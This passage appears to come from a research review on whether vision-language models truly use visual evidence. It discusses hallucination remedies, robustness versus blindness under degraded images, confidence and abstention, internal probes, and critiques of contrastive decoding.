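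Explicit reflection rose from at most 3% to between 19% and 31%. A method that has the model check its claims should produce some of that increase, so the accuracy gain of 6 to 11 points is the better measure. Nearly all of that gain came from having the model look again, since leaving out the summary lowered accuracy by only 0 to 4 points.

The experiment doesn't test removal of the false text as clearly. The paper's introduction describes replacing the false text with the summary, but its method section describes adding the summary to the existing text. The remedy can also restart the answer when it detects a contradiction, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how much these restarts helped.

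*Keep the Image in Mind* proposes storing observations, uncertainties and conclusions in separate fields. When the model looks at the image again, it can then revise a false observation and the reasoning that depends on it, instead of adding a conflicting sentence later in the answer.

Other remedies leave the text alone and strengthen the image's influence. Liu and colleagues increase attention to the image and subtract part of the model's text-only prediction:

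adjusted score = γ × score with image − (γ − 1) × score without image

The method sets γ to 1.1, which has little effect by itself. If a model gives "snow" a probability of 25% with a clear video and 20% without it, the adjusted probability is only about 26%. Most of the effect comes from the extra attention. With LLaVA, the full method cut the share of captions containing an invented object from 46.6% to 24.8%. Increasing attention further cut it to 7.8%, but a combined score that also rewards mentioning real objects fell from 75.9 to 62.6, so some of the reduction in hallucination came with a loss of useful content.

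Bu and colleagues increase attention only at words for which the image seems to matter most. With a limit of 512 tokens, this lowered InstructBLIP's share of invented objects from 28.5% to 20.6%. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell less, from 60.8% to 58.8%.

Pan and colleagues leave the model's reasoning in place, even when it is false, and intervene only at the final answer. There they shift some attention from the reasoning to relevant parts of the image. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average across six models and five benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers and made 1% to 3% of the right ones wrong.

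Training can help too. Qian and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for attending to the image when it was uncertain and trained it to reflect on its answers. Its accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 68.8% to 72.6%, compared with 69.7% when they rewarded only correct answers.

These gains concern errors the models made themselves, so they may not carry over to errors forced on them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on forced errors by adding captions and openings to the reasoning, some true and some false, to its training questions. The model became much better at resisting false captions in the prompt, but improved less when its own reasoning began with false text.

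## Does an unchanged answer show robustness or blindness?

A model that gives the same answer to a clean picture and a damaged one scores well on a robustness benchmark, because the damage did no harm. It may score badly on a grounding test, because losing part of the picture should have made a difference. Fan and colleagues, for example, give a model a higher robustness score the less its output varies across versions of an image, while Lan and colleagues take a small loss of accuracy as a sign that a model relies little on the details of the picture.

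Reading an unchanged answer as either robustness or blindness can be badly wrong. In Fan and colleagues' test, Phi3-Vision got a robustness score of 100 out of 100 even though it recognized only 1.8% of rotated objects, when random choice among the 90 classes would give 1.1%. GPT-4o got the same score with 29.8% correct. Part of the score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the model's results, and a model that is always wrong has a standard deviation of zero. But a small loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model was guessing from text, because what is left of the picture is often enough to answer the question.

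Suppose the signer in the weather forecast signs "rain", which the text alone favours by 4 to 1. With a clear video, the ideal reader's odds are 4 × 50, or 200 to 1, so it gives "rain" 99.5%. It gives "rain" 89% with the damaged video and 80% with no video. The ideal reader writes "rain" in all three cases, and so does a model that ignores the video and always gives "rain" 80%. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at the probabilities or show a video in which the signer signs "snow".

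### Four cases

What an answer shows depends on whether the damaged input still contains enough evidence for it.

| Evidence after the damage | Answer | Possible explanations | Deciding measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Kept | The model read the damaged input, or it guessed both times | A contradicting image, for which a different answer is right |
| Sufficient | Changed | The model can't read through the damage, or the strange input confused it | Human performance on the same input, then a control for strangeness |
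| Destroyed | Kept | The model guessed from the damaged input, but may have read the clean one | The option to abstain, and confidence; for the clean input, a contradicting image |
| Destroyed | Changed | The answer had depended on the lost evidence, or the model gives a fixed reply to strange inputs | The option to abstain, confidence, and the reply to a blank image |

Human performance has to come first, because it helps establish whether the evidence is still there. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* includes a test that blacks out each frame except for 24 of 128 narrow strips. Later frames show other strips, so the whole scene appears within a short time. With vertical strips, people kept 97% of their correct answers to questions about the order of events. With horizontal strips, they got only 20% right in a check with 25 videos, although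 the same share of each frame was visible. Three open-weight models averaged 12% or less in every layout. With vertical strips, this is a real failure to use evidence that people can use. With horizontal strips it says little about the models, because people failed too. (The paper nevertheless describes human accuracy as near-perfect across the layouts.)

A model can use the evidence in an image and still give the same answer after that evidence is removed, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove blindness. For example, it can see in a clean photograph that there is no spoon, then guess "no" when the photograph is blacked out. An image that contradicts the original answer tests directly whether the model used the photograph, as when Lan and colleagues replaced the object in question with a different one.

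### Confidence and the option to abstain

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested what happens to confidence as the evidence disappears. They added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, to identify the object in a red box from four options. Because they used a physical model of fog, one can calculate how much of an object's contrast remains:

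remaining contrast = e^(−3.912 × distance ÷ visibility)

Visibility here is the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, an object 13.8 metres away, the median depth of the scenes, keeps 42% of its contrast, and Qwen3-VL-2B was right 97% of the time. At 15.6 metres, 3% of the contrast remains and the model was right 74% of the time. At 7.8 metres, 0.1% remains and it was right 38% of the time. Its accuracy fell to chance at 3.9 metres. The figures in metres are approximate because the distances come from an estimated depth map.

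The table shows the model's internal confidence, which is the probability of the option it chose. In separate runs, Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option, worded in one of two ways.

| Input to Qwen3-VL-2B | Correct | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
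| Fog, 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| Plain grey image | 26% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 45% |

The model was as confident about a grey rectangle as about an object in fog. Three of the other models also kept an average internal confidence of 68% to 84% in the thickest fog. The fifth, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, but its confidence was already too low in light fog.

Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence was still informative while some evidence remained, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98 at 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres. At 1.95 metres the AUC fell to 0.53, as expected, since nothing can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The model's fault was that its average confidence stayed so far above its accuracy. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) likewise found that stated confidence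 stayed nearly constant as images got worse, while token probabilities still detected errors. But token probabilities can be useless for this too. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a constant confidence of about 99.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a common set of questions about photographs.

Letting the models abstain revealed more, but how often they did so depended on how the option was worded. When the option gave the image as the reason for not answering, four models abstained more roughly as their accuracy fell. But SmolVLM2 chose that option for 96% of the clear pictures, so its abstentions in fog aren't evidence that it noticed the fog. Abstention rates therefore need to be measured on clean images as well as damaged ones.

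The form of the question mattered too. When asked whether the object in the box was, say, a bus, the same four models abstained at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog, three of them answered "no" to almost everything, so they were right on 99% to 100% of the questions that named the wrong object and 0% to 1% of those that named the right one. If the correct answer had always been "no", these three models would have seemed almost fully robust to fog that hides nearly everything.

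An option to abstain can also exaggerate how much a model has lost. In the test with vertical strips, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about order fell from 74% to 8% when "cannot determine" was among the options, but only from 80% to 40% when it wasn't. The model apparently declined many questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly, by guessing or from what it could still see.

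Many robustness tests stop degrading the picture long before the evidence is gone. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the five standard fog levels of Hendrycks and Dietterich correspond to visibilities of 110 down to 55 metres. At these levels, all five models scored within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clear pictures. Such a test shows that light fog does little harm, but not whether a model detects when the evidence is gone.

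### From a clear scan to a black image

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, followed individual medical questions from a clean image to a completely black one. They used yes/no questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD), photographs of the retina to grade for diabetic eye disease (APTOS), and photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses (HAM10000). Every question also had an "I don't know" option. The procedure was:

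1. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly and confidently with the clean image. With two options, their threshold corresponds to a probability of about 91%.
2. Damage the image with noise or blur in 13 steps of increasing strength, and make it black in the 14th.
3. Find the first step at which the share of correct and confident answers is no higher than the score from always giving the same answer. This is the boundary.
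4. Count how often the model still answers at the boundary instead of choosing "I don't know".

MedGemma was the only one of three models to pass the first step often enough for the full analysis. Ovis, for instance, chose "I don't know" for every clean retina photograph.

| Images and damage | Boundary (step) | Still answered | Answered wrongly | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, noise | 4 | 65% | 38% | 35% |
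| Retina, blur | 7 | 16% | 9% | 84% |
| Skin, noise | 3 | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Skin, blur | 5 | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| Radiology, noise | 8 | 84% | 17% | 16% |
| Radiology, blur | 7 | 87% | 20% | 13% |

Hao and Floresca call every continued answer at the boundary a "mirage", even if it is correct. They point out that the boundary doesn't establish that the image no longer supports the answer, though the word suggests it. In radiology, 67% of all responses there were still correct, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer, so some of them may well have come from the image. The boundary also depends on how the score of a constant answer is estimated. A different estimate changes the figure for blurred retinas from 16% to 72%.

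The black image is a cleaner test because it certainly contains no evidence. In the noise series, MedGemma answered 37 of the 128 radiology questions correctly at every step, including the final black image. The right answer was "no" for 34 of these 37, and "no" was also the model's most common reply to a black image. The model seemed to recover on another 42 questions, losing the right answer and then returning to it, but there were only 2 such recoveries when the black image was excluded. On skin lesions, it gave diagnosis A for all 346 black images and so "recovered" exactly the 64 cases for which A was correct.

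To check how far the text alone gave the answers away, Hao and Floresca calculated an index without any image:

index = ln p(right answer | actual question) − ln p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

Only the radiology results are useful here, because the other two datasets repeat the same question for every image. For questions that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently with the clean image, the real wording made the right answer about 11 times as likely, on geometric average, as it was without a real question. The factor was 2.7 for the rest. Questions with a higher index were also somewhat more likely to get an answer at the boundary (AUC 0.67 for noise and 0.65 for blur). This suggests that guessable wording contributed modestly to both results. The index may also partly measure willingness to answer. A probability that rises elevenfold must start at about 9% or lower, so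 without a real question the model put most of its probability on other options, perhaps on "I don't know".

Reordering the answer options casts more doubt on the results. MedGemma chose "I don't know" for all 256 black retina images when that option came last, but never chose it when Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or middle of the list, so recognizing that there was nothing to see can't fully explain its refusals. Even with clean radiology images, it answered "no" to 66% of 120 questions with the options in their original order and "yes" to 78% with the order reversed. Tests of abstention should therefore vary the position of the "I don't know" option as well as its wording.

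### Internal change behind a stable answer

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside the model that the answer doesn't reveal. They altered images without changing the right answer, for example by shifting, cropping or rotating them (shifts were up to 16 pixels and rotations were 30 degrees), or by printing a short text such as "Answer is A" on them. They then compared how far Qwen3-VL-2B's hidden state moved with the average distance between its hidden states for two unrelated images.

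| Alteration | Movement of the hidden state (distance between unrelated images = 100%) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Cropping or padding | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Printed answer | 77.7% | 19.2% |

In Wani and colleagues' results, only the printed answer moved the hidden state nearly as far as a different image would, although their introduction says that most of the alterations did. That result is hard to interpret because they took the hidden state from an answer the model wrote in its own words. If the printed text led the model to phrase its answer differently, the hidden state would move even if the model still chose the same option.

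The printed answers changed far more of the model's choices than an empty box of the same size (4.3%) or random letters (6.4%) did. Most of the effect therefore came from the content of the text, which the model must have read. This means the model was not blind to the visual input, although a user would not want the printed text to change its answers.

If altering the picture changes the model's hidden state, the alteration reached the language model, which rules out one trivial reason for an unchanged answer. The change can't distinguish robustness from blindness, because a model that reads a rotated picture correctly may well represent the rotation internally. Its hidden state should then change while its answer stays the same.

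Measuring how the probabilities of the answers change is more informative. Wani and colleagues also use the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and its closest rival, and treat a shrinking gap as hidden instability. That is reasonable for a shifted image, which has lost almost no evidence. When the object in question has disappeared, however, a shrinking gap is a good sign, because the model should become less sure. Lan and colleagues found that their models did become less sure of many answers that stayed the same, which is evidence that the models used the object to some extent.

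### Lost evidence or confusion?

Few videos in a model's training data are likely to consist of random noise or black strips. Such input may change the model's answer only because it is strange, even if the model could have used the same evidence in a familiar form. This also makes it harder to conclude that a model was looking at the video when noise changes a correct answer, because the model may have depended on what the noise hid or may only have been confused by the noise.

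REVEAL includes a control for this objection, the Sequential Mosaic test. The researchers cut still images into quarters and showed them either as four video frames, one quarter per frame, or together in a 2 × 2 grid. No single quarter was enough to answer the question. Some images had different animals in different quarters, and others had a word printed across the centre.

| | One quarter per frame | One grid |
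|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 49% |

The paper argues that strangeness would have lowered both scores, so the gap must come from an inability to combine information across frames. The control shows that the models could often use the fragments when they received them together, but the two conditions aren't equally strange. Four quarters in their proper places make up an ordinary picture, and the paper describes the grid condition as the whole image. A video that shows one quarter at a time is much less familiar, so its strangeness could still explain part of the gap.

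Another, very small experiment in REVEAL answers the objection better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received drawings divided between frames and had to say which points were connected by lines. It failed every time, even when the lines were 10 pixels wide. When the drawings were divided in the same ways, it answered a question about the positions of objects correctly every time, so the strange format didn't completely stop it from using the frames. The researchers also found that no visual token in the model's encoder attended to tokens from a different pair of frames, which would explain why it couldn't follow a line from one pair to the next. However, all five runs in each condition gave the same result, so each condition amounts to little more than one example.

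None of this applies to noise, blur or dropped frames, which destroy information instead of spreading it over several frames. For these, a researcher could train one copy of the model on damaged inputs and another on the same questions without pictures. If only the first copy recovers the right answers that the original missed on new damaged inputs, the evidence was still there and the original couldn't use it. If the first copy doesn't recover them, the evidence may be gone or the training may have been inadequate.

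### Ignoring a forced opening

Forced wrong openings raise a similar problem. After a false opening, a model may go back to translating what the video shows because it processes the video well, or because it continues text so badly that the opening hardly affects it. The rain and snow example can illustrate this with two invented models, both translating a clear video in which the signer signs "snow".

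| | Good language model | Poor language model |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only odds of rain, no opening | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Text-only odds of rain, false opening | 25 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| How far the video favours snow for this model | 50 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Probability of snow, no opening | 93% | 67% |
| Probability of snow, false opening | 67% | 67% |

With the false opening, both models give "snow" the same probability. The poor language model makes much less use of the video, but it looks more robust if the experimenter measures how much the opening lowers that probability, because its probability doesn't change.

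If a forced opening barely changes what a system writes without the video, then ignoring that opening when the video is present doesn't show how well the system sees. TwoStream-SLT may be such a system, because some of its apparent successes in the test by Hamidullah and colleagues were ungrammatical continuations of the opening.

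## Do these tests explain hallucination?

Researchers use these tests to support three different claims about hallucination, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Damage to the visual input raises hallucination | The same model on the same items, clean and damaged |
| Outputs that depend little on the visual input are more often hallucinated | Reliance measured for each output, and a comparison with simpler warning signs such as low confidence |
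| The language prior causes hallucination on clean inputs | Signs that the model had the evidence, and an experiment in which weakening only the prior removes the error |

There is good evidence that damage raises hallucination. In the experiment by Hamidullah and colleagues, the adapted CHAIR score rose with every increase in noise. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph and added noise to that object only. As the noise rose from 0% to 90%, the share of wrong answers rose from 39% to 75%. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues assembled 2,671 pairs of intact and damaged images to study the same problem in document reading.

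A hallucination under heavy noise doesn't explain one on a clean image. When the video is damaged, even the ideal reader in the rain and snow example relies on the text. If a model still writes "rain" when the video is clear, that output could have either of two causes. Its language model may not have used the evidence for snow, or its encoder may have passed on too little of that evidence, which is a perception failure.

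### Does low reliance predict hallucination?

Hamidullah and colleagues' reliability score predicted CHAIR, but for the gloss-free system it did no better than text-only signals. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether hallucinated answers rely less on the image. It took about 3,700 POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes", mostly correctly, and measured how much higher the log-odds of "yes" were with the real image than with a noisy copy. This difference should be smaller for answers that rely less on the image. It averaged 3.3 for hallucinated answers and 3.6 for correct ones, and separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52.

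When the counterfactual input instead kept only the least important visual tokens, the gains were 1.6 and 3.1, and the AUC rose to 0.69. So low reliance can be a modest warning sign, depending on the counterfactual. Neither counterfactual isolates the prior, because a simple classifier could still tell from the model's internal state on the damaged input whether the object was present (AUC 0.78 and 0.80).

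In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the model's word scores with and without visual input throughout an answer. They find that hallucinations cluster and that intervening early reduces the clustering. These findings are consistent with both text inertia and a gradual loss of grounding.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) compares whole models instead of single outputs. Models that relied more on context hallucinated more on unedited photographs, even after the researchers allowed for the models' bias towards answering "yes" or "no". But five of the six other measures they tried predicted the hallucination rates better.

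*ROT* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit a simple account in which hallucinations come from the language prior. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote captions, its hidden states for hallucinated words were less similar to the image context than those for correct words, as expected, but they were also less similar to the text context. This is only weak evidence against that account, because a word can follow from the prior's learned patterns without resembling the text before it.

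### Missing evidence or ignored evidence?

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* used linear probes to look for perception failures inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a model's internal vectors. Some were trained to detect whether a video ran forwards or backwards, and others whether the camera was zooming in, zooming out, panning left or panning right.

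| Where the probe read | Direction of time (guessing: 50%) | Camera motion (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| Language model, layers 3 and 9 | 66.2% and 67.9% | 32–37% |
| Language model, layers 18 and 26 | 51.4% and 53.0% | 32–37% |

The paper concludes that the model encodes the direction of time and then overrides it with its expectations, but never encodes camera motion. The models' answers fit this conclusion. They often describe reversed videos as if they ran forwards, for example saying that a candle is melting when the video shows it growing back. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name one of six camera motions, it was right 15% of the time, slightly below the 17% expected from guessing, while people were right 98% of the time.

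The two signals differ less sharply than their labels suggest. At the encoder, the probe for time gets 46% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, compared with 19% for camera motion. A failed linear probe also shows only that the signal isn't there in a simple form. Camera motion could plausibly be absent, though, because the encoder starts from small patches spanning two frames, while panning or zooming moves the whole picture.

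For the direction of time, the probe results of 73.1% at the encoder and 53.0% in the language model aren't directly comparable, because the encoder probe read a summary of the whole sequence while the language model probes read only the last visual token. The fall from 67.9% to 51.4% between layers 9 and 18 is a fair comparison. Even so, the earlier layers may already have passed the information to the question tokens, which the probes didn't read. And if the model's expectations merely outweighed the visual evidence, that evidence would still be readable. Showing that expectations are at fault would require restoring the signal in the late layers and checking whether the model then describes the video as reversed.

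Veikherman and colleagues applied the same distinction to errors on about 6,000 photographs. Their probe takes the vectors for the part of the image showing the object and checks whether the language model's output layer would rank the right word, such as "yellow", above the other colours. Together with a second probe for the object itself, it found the necessary evidence in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After allowing for mistakes by the probes, they estimated that the shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. This estimate assumes that the probes' false-positive rate is no higher than the rate at which they still find evidence after 30% noise. The probes may also partly reflect the prior, because the vectors for a banana could favour "yellow" whatever its colour in the photograph.

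The model may also have left the evidence unused because it took the colour from a neighbouring object, not because a prior dominated. When the researchers increased attention to the right object, they corrected 25% of the errors for which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. This supports the distinction between errors with and without evidence, but three quarters of the errors with unused evidence remain unexplained.

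The evidence that the prior causes hallucination is stronger when the wrong answer is also the expected one. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied ten models using pictures such as one of a blue banana. Models that gave the wrong answer encoded the visual evidence as strongly as those that gave the right one.

*Seeing or Knowing?* (July 2026) also treats the two problems separately. It uses image reconstruction to test whether visual information is available, and a new benchmark, WhatIfVis, to measure how far a model follows the image or its prior. A single model can fail in both directions. When told to consider only the image, it said a horse had the usual four legs, though the horse in the picture did not. When told to ignore the image, it said the outer shell of a watermelon is red, a mistake it would not have made if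 it always followed its prior.

### Plausible objects and false presuppositions

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of hallucination by asking different kinds of question. Their benchmark, HalluScope, has two sets of 3,000 images. For one baseball scene, they ask whether there is a bat (there is), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but likely). A fourth question asks which logo is on the cap, which assumes there is one, and the model passes only if it rejects that assumption. The table shows the results for one set.

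| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Likely absent object | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that perception is mostly reliable and that the errors come from learned associations and, even more, from the question's wording. The results for likely objects don't establish this. Seeing that a baseball field has no statue is easier than telling a cap from a helmet, so a model could do well on unrelated objects and still perceive likely ones poorly.

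The false-premise questions are better evidence. InternVL3.5-8B was right about the likely object in 64.9% of images but rejected the premise in only 41.6%. In at least 23% of images, it therefore denied the object was there when asked directly but accepted it when the question presupposed it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figure is at least 48%. Poor perception can't explain these cases, unless the direct denials were lucky guesses. But these questions were misleading, so the result doesn't show how often the prior causes errors when the question is neutral.

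In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models to describe the wrong number of objects, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but accepted it more often as the number of objects grew. The researchers traced the effect to a small set of attention heads, the components that determine which tokens a layer draws information from. Larger groups are harder to count, so even a model that weighs the evidence properly would rely more on the prompt for them. To judge how far the models over-relied on the prompt, we need to know how well they count without a misleading number.

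### Repairing what is printed

A model transcribing a printed page should output exactly what is printed, however unlikely the text. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional text recognition programs on Ancient Greek and Arabic. They rearranged letters and made clean images of the resulting nonsense. A model that relies on its language prior might "repair" the words instead of copying them.

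| Increase in wrongly transcribed characters | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | 13–42 points | 11–26 points |
| Traditional programs | 3–6 points | 3–6 points |

Changing only the word order had little effect, at most 1.7 points. The results fit the idea of repair, but the models may simply be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters, as Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge.

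One test on real Greek pages compared the probabilities of the models' words with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, the image contributed less to wrong but plausible words than to simple confusions between similar letters, as one would expect if the model had guessed the words. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the plausible words than to the letter confusions. Two models can therefore make the same kind of plausible mistake for different reasons.

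Newer models still make such repairs. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes cases in which leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, detected that a word was misspelled but corrected the spelling when they were supposed to copy it. These are unusually clear examples of an override because the models perceived the misspelling, but the paper doesn't measure how common such cases are.

### Hallucinations that start from the picture

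Some hallucinations depend on the image. In *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026), masking the part of the picture that seemed to suggest an absent object corrected 23.5% of the hallucinations, while masking a control region corrected only 2.2%. The models had used the picture but relied on misleading evidence in it.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) masked the image regions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B paid most attention. Roughly two thirds of the hallucinated objects then disappeared from the output, and the paper attributes these to uncertain visual evidence. It attributes the third that remained to expectations from the context. For these objects, the model's attention moved to other regions after the masking. Its internal vectors for those regions corresponded to objects that were in the picture, but the model still named the absent one.

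Changing the encoder gives causal evidence about perception. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 82.2% on POPE with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. Vision therefore matters, but the improvement doesn't show that the prior was harmless, because stronger visual evidence could outweigh a prior that hasn't changed.

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested directly whether the prior causes false "yes" answers. They asked three models 10,791 questions to which the right answer was "no", such as whether a denim jacket is leather, and repeated each question with a plain grey image. If the prior causes the errors, a model should already lean towards "yes" with the grey image. That lean had a rank correlation of only 0.07 to 0.18 with the errors. A classifier based on the lean was right about 59% of the time, compared with 58%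 for always giving the more common answer.

This is evidence against explaining the answers to such questions by a simple prior. However, a grey image can't reveal expectations that depend on recognizing something in the scene, such as expecting a glove on a baseball field. The prior also mattered more for some attributes than for others. The correlation between the model's lean towards a word and that word's error rate was 0.42 for colours but 0.03 for materials.

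Zhang and colleagues also report that the "visual signal" predicts the errors, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84. But this signal is the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when it is given the real image. That preference determines the answer, so it would predict the errors whatever their cause.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding turns the damage test into a remedy. At each step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the clean image and once with a degraded copy. The method then lowers the scores of words that do well even with the degraded copy, on the assumption that they come from the language prior:

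adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with clean image − α × score with degraded image

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the log-odds of one against the other. The constant α sets the strength and is commonly 1. (Liu and colleagues' remedy for text inertia contains the same subtraction with α = 0.1 and no image in place of a degraded one.)

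| | Score of "rain" | Score of "snow" | Probability of "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 2.2 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Degraded video | 2.0 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.6 = 3.4 | 73% |

The model now writes "snow". Whether this is an improvement depends on why it preferred "rain". In the example, the clean video multiplies the odds of snow by 3.3. If the degraded video contains no evidence at all, the formula works out as

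adjusted odds = text-only odds × (effect of the clean video)^(1 + α)

So with α = 1, the method counts the visual evidence twice and leaves the prior in place. This helps if the signing clearly shows "snow" and the model underused it. If the signing really favours "snow" by only 3.3 to 1, "rain" was the better guess, and the method replaces it with a worse one. If the signer signed "rain" and the encoder misread it, the method amplifies the misreading. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous.

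Leng and colleagues introduced the image version in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), using noise to degrade the picture. The table shows results for the hardest type of POPE question, where the absent objects are ones that would be likely to appear in the picture. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

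| Model | Accuracy, before → after | "Yes" to absent objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.1% → 76.1% | 29% → 37% |
| Qwen-VL | 75.5% → 80.0% | 20% → 24% |
| InstructBLIP | 70.6% → 75.1% | 43% → 36% |

Accuracy rose in all three models. Two of them hallucinated more objects, but their accuracy still rose because they more often recognized objects that were there.

Variants from 2026 choose more carefully what to degrade. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, point out that noise over the whole picture can destroy the evidence for real objects too. They damage only the regions that matter most for the question, and add the scores from a second copy in which those regions are strengthened:

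adjusted score = original score + α × score with strengthened image − γ × score with damaged image

They report accuracy gains of up to 6.5%. *Contrast Where It Matters* uses a map of the model's attention to the image both to make the altered image and to guide later decoding.

### Do the gains prove that the prior was at fault?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found two other explanations for contrastive decoding's gains on POPE. One is that it generally makes the model more likely to say "yes". On a set of questions where LLaVA-1.5-7B had said "yes" too rarely (39% of the time, when half the answers should be "yes"), contrastive decoding raised that share to 46% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a set where the model already said "yes" 54% of the time, it raised the share to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling the model to answer "yes"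 if possible produced comparable gains.

The other explanation is an additional rule that stops the subtraction from promoting absurd words. It removes every word whose probability is below a fraction β, usually 0.1, of the most probable word's. In one example, the model gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so random sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The rule removes every word below 9.1%, which leaves only "no". Sampling then always picks the most probable word, as greedy search does, and the error disappears without any comparison between images.

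Bendre and colleagues confirmed this for captions. The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained an invented object.

| Method | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% |
| Sampling with the additional rule alone | 53.4% |
| Random numbers in place of the contrast, with the rule | 51.4% |
| Greedy search | 50.0% |

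Random numbers of similar size worked better than the contrast. The contrast also raised the scores of 67% of the hallucinated objects the model mentioned and 61% of the real ones, although the method relies on it lowering the scores of hallucinated objects. On POPE, adding the same constant in favour of one answer to every question gave 86.9% accuracy, more than greedy search (85.5%) or any of the three contrastive methods tested. The POPE analysis covers one older model, but the caption results were similar for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, where greedy search again did best.

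A remedy can also succeed by making models answer "no" more often. On questions about colours, Zhang and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding raised the rate of false "yes" answers by about 4 percentage points in all three models. Their own correction, which subtracts part of the lean a model shows when given the grey image, lowered that rate by 12 to 17 points. But accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points, because the models also denied more colours that were there.

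Neither explanation easily accounts for one of the results in *Reading or Guessing?*. The models were transcribing text, not answering yes-or-no questions, and Karamolegkou and colleagues used greedy search from the start. Visual contrastive decoding still reduced the character error rate on Arabic by 3.0 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, though it had no significant effect on Greek. M3ID, another contrastive method, lowered the two models' error rates on Greek by 1.1 and 1.7 points but raised them on Arabic by 7.8 and 2.9. If both methods worked by removing the influence of the same prior, one would expect them to help with the same script.
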